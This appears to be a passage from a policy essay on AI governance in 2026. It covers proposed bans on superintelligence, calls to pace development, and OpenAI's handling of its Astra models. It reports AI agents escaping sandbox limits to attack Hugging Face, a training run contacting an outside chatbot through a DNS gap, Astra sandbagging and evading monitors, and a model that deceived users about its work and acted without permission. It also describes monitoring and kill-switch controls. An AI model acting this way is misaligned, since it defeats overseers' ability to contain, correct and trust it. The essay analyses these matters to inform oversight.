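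Public support is easier to measure. The organisers' own polling found that 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. But the Statement doesn't specify which countries' publics have to agree or how large a majority is enough.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants a cap on computing power instead. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* give an example in which the US government asks companies to stop any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, then negotiates an agreement with China and other countries that can make advanced chips. A new international agency oversees the cap. Clusters that can perform at least 10¹⁸ FLOP a second need special verification. A cluster just below that speed would take about 32 years to reach the cap,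 so inspectors can concentrate on the large ones.

The agency could lower the cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if that were "deemed safe and advisable", a standard Aguirre suggests setting at "provable safety guarantees". Formal guarantees for frontier models are only at about readiness level 2, so a cap that cannot be raised without them might stay in place indefinitely. Aguirre sets a lower standard for the most capable systems below the cap. Their developers need approval for a safety plan before training, and a safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. An agency under pressure to raise the cap might well accept this lower standard instead.

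In Aguirre's example, the United States would also tell other countries that it might lift its own pause if they refused to take similar steps. This gives them a reason to cooperate, but it means the pause could end without proof of safety.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. People could keep using existing models. Inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

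MIRI's cap is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, but better algorithms would erode the difference. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at MIRI's cap would match one at Aguirre's after

ln 1,000 / ln 3 = 6.3 years.

That is why the agreement also restricts research on algorithms, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea.

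Scher and colleagues leave the exit condition open to negotiation. It might include an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project. This is easier to reach than a mathematical proof. But the field's record would come from models within the limits, and Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in models so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Years of success with weaker models would be encouraging, but they would not settle whether the methods work on stronger ones. The monitored project is therefore probably the most important condition, because the council could let one supervised group proceed without reopening the race to everyone.

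When the FDA rejects an application, it sends the company a letter listing what was wrong. None of the three AI proposals gives developers such specific goals. A body setting AI requirements that can't yet write such a list could at least name who will decide whether to grant permission, and require that decision-maker to publish every two years what evidence is still missing.

### Asking for time rather than proof

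The best-known appeals of 2026 are much less strict. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that AI that automates its own development could outpace people's ability to control it, and asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They wanted an "option to buy time" and did not ask any company to stop.

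In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. Companies would not have to halt training, he writes, but they would take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

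Whether slowing progress is enough depends on how well anyone can estimate how long a safeguard will take to develop. Suppose a safeguard will take 18 months and models will become dangerous in 12. Cutting the pace of progress by a third delays the danger to month 18, just as the safeguard is ready. If the safeguard depends on a discovery, as methods for finding a model's concealed aims may, nobody can calculate the right pace. Slowing progress still makes it more likely that the safeguard will be ready in time, but only withholding permission until it exists ensures that dangerous models aren't developed first.

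The appeals also don't shift the burden of proof. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that companies can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or how he would find out that he was wrong. The FDA doesn't rely on a drug company's belief in its product, even if that belief is just as sincere.

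### How companies and governments have responded

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in July that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. In September he backed Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but he expected companies to withhold new abilities from the public rather than slow their research, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

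By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the companies are doing useful things but have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. This shortfall is a bad sign for any ban on AI, because whoever decides when to lift the ban would need at least that much access.

Governments have been less receptive. The commentator Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The White House later agreed to a voluntary accord with leading companies that, according to Amodei, calls for steps similar to embedded evaluators. It also set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei now wants American legislation that would require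 risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely.

No government has adopted any of the three proposed bars, and Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for theirs. Some slowing may need less preparation than the July letter suggests. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* claims that the American government could already require its own companies to pace development, and that this would take little time to set up. That is plausible for a handful of companies in one country, but the letter asks for tools that would work across borders.

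### Acting before the evidence is in

The main argument for withholding permission is that some mistakes can't be undone. A regulator can recall a bad drug, but it may be impossible to recall an AI system that has escaped human control. Experience before the first disaster may also be misleading. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was lost, and that this record contributed to engineers neglecting warnings.

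Another argument is that waiting for evidence means waiting too long, because the evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing. Much AI research depends on money from companies that regulation would affect, and harms that are hard to measure get less attention. The tobacco industry delayed regulation for years by demanding more proof.

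The paper supports a ban on superintelligence less strongly than it may seem to. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They think limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules now. All 15 policies they recommend are process rules, such as registering models, reporting incidents and paying for outside risk assessments. A ban on superintelligence is about as substantive as a rule can be, so its supporters need a further argument, and their best one is irreversibility.

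In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject any attempt to estimate the risk. Casper and colleagues quote their reason: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." This is a fair criticism of Scher and colleagues, who rely heavily on a 10% chance of extinction that comes from surveys and the opinions of prominent people rather than from measurements.

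But without data, nobody can show that the risk is low either. Even the loosest limit on mass-casualty accidents that Koessler and colleagues cite is far below 10%, so the case for caution doesn't depend on the 10% figure. The FDA also requires trials without first estimating the chance that a particular drug is dangerous, though it has long experience of drugs that looked promising and failed. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore stronger against barring a whole field than against barring a few systems that somebody has specific reasons to fear.

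### Lost benefits and rivals who don't join

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, a long ban on better AI could delay cures, and many patients could die waiting for them. Scher and colleagues reply that their agreement keeps current models in use and exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars. This would reduce the number of deaths, but wouldn't help if the cures depend on more capable general models.

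Suppose that a bar lasts ten years and that a catastrophe would cost the equivalent of 1,000 years of AI's benefits. Both figures are invented. The bar is then worth its cost if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than

10 / 1,000 = 1 percentage point.

The ban passes that seemingly easy test only if people use the ten years to find better methods. If they lift it knowing no more than before, they have only postponed the same risk. The calculation also treats benefits to later generations as a substitute for benefits now, even though people who die during the wait won't receive them.

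A ban may also benefit developers it doesn't cover. *Radical Optionality* warns that strict rules could drive AI development to countries with less oversight, and Anthropic made a similar argument about careless rivals when it dropped its promise to pause. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps two years without worldwide enforcement, so they want a global agreement with monitored chips, inspections and sanctions.

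The reply is consistent, but it makes the bar depend on a second immature method, verification. Nobody has verified an agreement of this kind, and the technology for remotely checking what a chip is doing is at an early stage. Scher and colleagues would instead rely on inspectors with physical access. That might work while advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers, but they warn that it will get harder as chips spread.

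The objection about rivals also shows only that a pause by some developers could fail, not that a pause by all would be wrong. Amodei combines these claims when he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want one if every relevant party joined. If he would, the disagreement is mostly about verification, and governments could fund work on that now. If he wouldn't, better verification won't change his mind.

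### Safety methods that need capable models

Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't deceive or carry out attacks in any serious way, so studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from bacteria. If this is right, withholding permission in 2023 until safety methods existed would have delayed those methods. Defences against jailbreaks and tests for hidden aims have improved largely because researchers had models to try them on.

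Amodei's argument supports a bar better now than it once did. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, researchers could use that time without training anything more capable. They might eventually run out of things to learn from current models, which is a reason to review the bar regularly rather than reject it.

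Some researchers hope that more capable AI will solve the alignment problem. Scher and colleagues answer that there may be no system that is both capable enough to solve it and safe enough to use. The automated researchers that worked on ten known faults are a partial exception, since they made real progress on small models under supervision. But people already knew how to measure those faults, and nobody can yet justify trusting a system to look for hidden aims in its successor.

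The details of a cap can also hinder safety work. Under Aguirre's accounting rules, a model's total includes its original training plus any later training. Any further training of a model already above the cap would therefore be banned, even if it were meant to make the model safer.

Drug regulators avoid this problem by letting companies test an unapproved drug on a few people under supervision. A ban on an AI model could also let licensed teams study and retrain the model on isolated computers, with outside inspectors present and no customer access. The licence should limit how capable the model may be, because a sufficiently capable model might escape and harm people outside the experiment, which a drug trial can't do.

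## When the requirement falls due before the method is ready

If an activity may not start until a safety method exists, a late method only lengthens the wait. Any other kind of requirement can take effect while engineers are still working on the method. Suppose a company's agent monitor has to catch 95% of incidents from 1 July 2027, and on that day it catches 90%. The company then has to decide what to do with its agents, probably while customers are waiting for them.

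### Six ways to handle a shortfall

The company can choose one of six responses or combine several.

| Response | What the company would do | When it makes sense | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Switch the agents off until the monitor passes | The harm could be irreversible and nothing else prevents it | What has stopped, what is still running, and the test result that will end the stop |
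| Delay | Keep the present agents and postpone the next model | The present system is tolerable and the remaining work is predictable | The old date, the new date, the cause and the work left |
| Narrow the use | Let agents read files but not send them | A few uses or users cause most of the danger | Which uses are off limits, who is exempt, and tests of whether the limits hold |
| Use an interim safeguard | Have staff approve every file that leaves the network | The substitute blocks the same route to harm | The substitute's own test results, the risk it leaves and its expiry date |
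| Grant a waiver | Run the agents for three months with the 90% monitor | The shortfall is small and money or repairs can undo the harm | The figure missed, who signed, why, the expiry date and any earlier waivers |
| Rewrite the requirement | Lower the minimum to 90% for good | The original figure rested on a mistake | Both texts, and the evidence that changed between them |

With 40 serious incidents a year, a 90% monitor misses four instead of the two that the company can tolerate. A three-month waiver adds

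40 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.5

expected missed incidents, which may be acceptable. If the company renews the waiver every quarter, it will miss two extra incidents a year and will have lowered its minimum without admitting it. It could halve the agents' work instead. If the number of incidents halves too, the weaker monitor misses only two a year, and the company stays within its tolerance while engineers finish the job.

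Waiving a requirement and rewriting it can have the same effect on safety, but they leave different records. Under a waiver, the monitor still counts as a failure and someone has to keep explaining why it is in use, whereas a rewrite lets the same monitor pass. Rewriting is sometimes right, but outsiders can judge it only if they can compare the old and new requirements and see what the company learned in between.

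When a company stops work, it should write down at the start what must be true before work can resume. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether it resumed because the safeguard was ready or because the company no longer wanted to wait. A delay needs dated steps for the same reason. American railways had such steps under their second deadline but not their first.

### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI used most of these responses in the second half of 2026, after one of its models reached a capability level for which the company had promised safeguards without defining them.

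OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises safeguards for models that reach either of two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in any of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Safeguards are adequate if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

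A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

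The halt therefore depended on OpenAI specifying the safeguards, which is easier than building them and showing that they work. Other clauses covered those steps. For each safeguard, OpenAI was to choose a measure and a minimum threshold, called an "efficacy threshold". A group of senior staff would assess the safeguards and make a recommendation, the company's leaders would decide, and a committee of the board would oversee them, but nobody outside the company had a vote.

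OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Leaving that level blank in April 2025 was as reasonable as Anthropic leaving its higher safety levels blank in 2023, and carried the same risk.

The framework described one case in which OpenAI could weaken its required safeguards, namely when another developer had released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI then had to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Announcing the change is a good rule for any waiver. OpenAI did not invoke this clause when it announced its decisions about Astra.

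### From suspicion to release in four weeks

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got round the limits on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure and set up unauthorised communication channels, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates this conclusion to the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also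 voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI did not give the exact dates, but it later wrote that the pause followed the Hugging Face attack. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards. Some training of Astra met the new security rules and went ahead, but a "significant number" of other jobs had to wait.

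OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

The evidence of Astra's ability was strong. Astra got a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

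OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It refuses advanced cybersecurity work for most customers. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to those functions, and planned to add more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

### Whether OpenAI kept the promise

The answer depends on when Astra reached the Critical level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had already determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, and that the company's framework committed it to pausing development at that point. OpenAI's own post that day cited only preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

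Fortune reads the commitment as requiring OpenAI to stop all development of Astra in August unless it had already specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped only part of that work. As OpenAI worded the commitment, the duty began on 1 September. By then the company had judged the safeguards sufficient, so the promised halt never took effect.

OpenAI deserves some credit for restricting work on Astra as soon as it couldn't rule out the danger, rather than waiting for proof. But a developer that decides when to declare that a threshold has been reached can finish its safeguards first, so that the strictest clause in its policy never applies. Whoever sets the requirement can prevent this by starting the duty on the day the developer can no longer rule out the capability, which for Astra would have been 6 August.

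The public record also suggests that OpenAI wrote its safeguard standard for the Critical level after the model had reached that level, or at least after OpenAI suspected that it had. The 2025 framework contained no such standard, and on 18 August OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework. On 1 September it said that safeguards at this level must stop malicious users from attacking well-defended systems with Astra, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. Staff may have had earlier drafts, but nobody outside OpenAI could compare the safeguards with a standard that predated the test results.

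It matters that the standard is set before the results are known, because people who already have the results know which standard the model will pass. OpenAI's announcements of 1 and 3 September don't give the efficacy thresholds that its framework calls for, so readers can't tell from them whether the reported figures are good enough.

### The evidence for Astra's safeguards

On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for cyber help, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four fifths, a large improvement over one generation. But if each attempt is independent, someone who makes eight attempts still has about an even chance (1 − 0.915⁸ = 51%) of getting the model to comply at least once. Classifiers and account checks may then stop that person. The 91.5% figure doesn't account for these safeguards or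 for attackers who study Astra's refusals and adapt to them.

The other comparison used a honeypot, a tempting target that testers plant to see whether a model will go after it. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the July attack and gave each model a chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI notes that it ran the tests without its cyber safeguards, so the results do not show how the models behave in normal use.

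The zero is harder to interpret because OpenAI didn't publish the number of tests with it, so outsiders can't apply the 3/n rule. OpenAI also built the test around a failure it already knew about, after training Astra with particular attention to respecting security limits. The result is therefore good evidence that OpenAI fixed that failure, but weaker evidence about other failures. In late September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an earlier version of Astra, also without OpenAI's cyber filters, sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its task, more often than Sol did.

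The most worrying finding came from OpenAI's own *Safety overview* (2026), which reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on the model's reasoning, some of the difference may be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

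OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Regulators can use this figure even though it doesn't measure how much the monitors catch. It makes it harder for other large developers to claim that monitoring on this scale is impractical. It also shows that a rival could, by not monitoring, save about a sixth of the total computing power needed to run and monitor a model.

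OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the July attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the engineers who built the system already knew about that attack, so a better test would use new attacks that an outside team designed in secret.

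OpenAI ran the main tests itself and judged whether the results were good enough. Its overview mentions external jailbreak testing but doesn't name the testers. In August it had promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's capabilities, which is different from testing whether its safeguards work. The British institute's findings came out more than three weeks after the release, so the public couldn't weigh them beforehand.

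### The September escape and the shelved release

On 20 September a model in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff weren't sure whether it was supposed to stop. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

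In August OpenAI had said that, for the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If that rule applied here, detection was fast enough but the response took about five times as long as allowed. In the agent monitor example, two and a half hours would be enough to send out the whole one-terabyte model. Under a requirement that covers only the alert, this incident would have counted as a success, so whoever sets the requirement also needs to set a time limit for stopping the activity.

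OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other use of tools by its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, an article by the Russian news site The Insider. OpenAI left a better record of this pause than of the August one, because outsiders know what triggered it, how long it lasted and what changed before work resumed. They still lack an independent test of whether the new isolation works.

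During that pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had escaped. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI did so because the new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

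OpenAI's head of safety systems described both faults as steps backwards from the previous model. Judging a model against its predecessor is a parity standard. It is easy to apply when nobody can say how much deception is tolerable, and here it stopped a release, but it provides much less protection if the previous model was barely acceptable. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by stopping, since it had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and could go on selling it. The company rejected only this version and hoped to reuse the same base model for further training.

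Anthropic's pauses that year are less well documented. In mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report by the Greek technology site InfoCom, notes that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it described as unrelated to any safety incident. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, so these steps were largely voluntary, and it deserves credit for taking them. But without a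 published condition for starting or ending such a pause, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic stopped soon enough or resumed too early.

### Safety cases before training

Both of OpenAI's escapes happened during internal testing or training, so a safety case for releasing a finished model would not have covered them. On 29 September OpenAI proposed guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, with safety cases as the long-term aim. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases an "aspirational north star", because OpenAI doubted that a case for an AI model could yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant. The guidelines didn't cover the use of models after training, inside or outside the company.

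Several of the measures would give a safety case something to rest on:

- Developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop if the rate passes a set limit.
- The programs that score a model's work never see its written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its thoughts.
- Records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can edit afterwards.
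- Staff attack the isolated training environments with recent versions of the model to find gaps.
- A serious alert reaches someone on duty and pauses the run automatically.

By November OpenAI had turned part of the proposal into a rule. A research job that uses a model as an agent now needs an approved safety case, and a system called Control Room can stop the job. Each job has an identity number. Before a model produces any output, the software that runs it checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If somebody has stopped the job, the model produces nothing more, regardless of what the job's own software does. If Control Room fails, the models it covers stop too.

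OpenAI says the model's output ends at most 35 seconds after the order to stop. At the example company's traffic limit, an agent could send about 4.4 gigabytes in that time, less than 0.5% of the model. This should fix the fault that let the September run continue. However, the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job, and in September that decision was part of the problem. CIOL also reports that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

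It is right to require a safety case before the training run. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so an early safety case has to rely on containment, monitoring and the behaviour of earlier versions. Developers therefore need to revise it as training goes on, and to decide at the start which findings would stop the run. Approval means little if it comes from the team that wants to train the model. OpenAI could publish at least a summary of each safety case for its largest runs, including reviewers' objections.

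OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised revision of its Preparedness Framework by early December. In a separate document about its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI wrote that it would keep using the Preparedness Framework to manage the most serious risks. In the meantime, it has relied on the Critical rating again. On 5 November it gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Restricting the model's use makes sense because it had already helped to build working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux, and defenders need to find such flaws first. But much of the protection then depends on OpenAI's vetting, which would be easier to judge with a record of how many customers OpenAI turned away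 and whether any it accepted misused the model.

### Outsiders inside the company

On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would examine its safety work from inside. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

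Apollo's part is close to an outside review of a safety case. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months checking whether training rewarded models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce has only six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

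The terms for publishing the results are better than those for access. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's summary of them. OpenAI may ask for cuts to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

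In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers say OpenAI's new AI safety programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

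The restriction on conversations is probably the more damaging one. An assessor could see from test results that a run continued for two and a half hours after an alert, but would need to talk to an employee to learn that nobody was sure whether to stop it. The assessors also arrived more than two months after OpenAI released Astra, too late to influence that release, though they can improve later decisions. A court might eventually obtain more evidence. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to demand records that OpenAI would not have published voluntarily.

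On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the whole industry adopt limits on how capable its models may become. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each limit, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They cited the competitive disadvantage from the September pause as a reason for common rules, but did not specify how to enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

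OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' values, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

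OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Developers would agree on this standard before anyone trained the model, which would correct the order of events that weakened the case for Astra. This standard might also have kept Astra off the market for longer, since OpenAI's own tests found it harder to monitor than the model it replaced.
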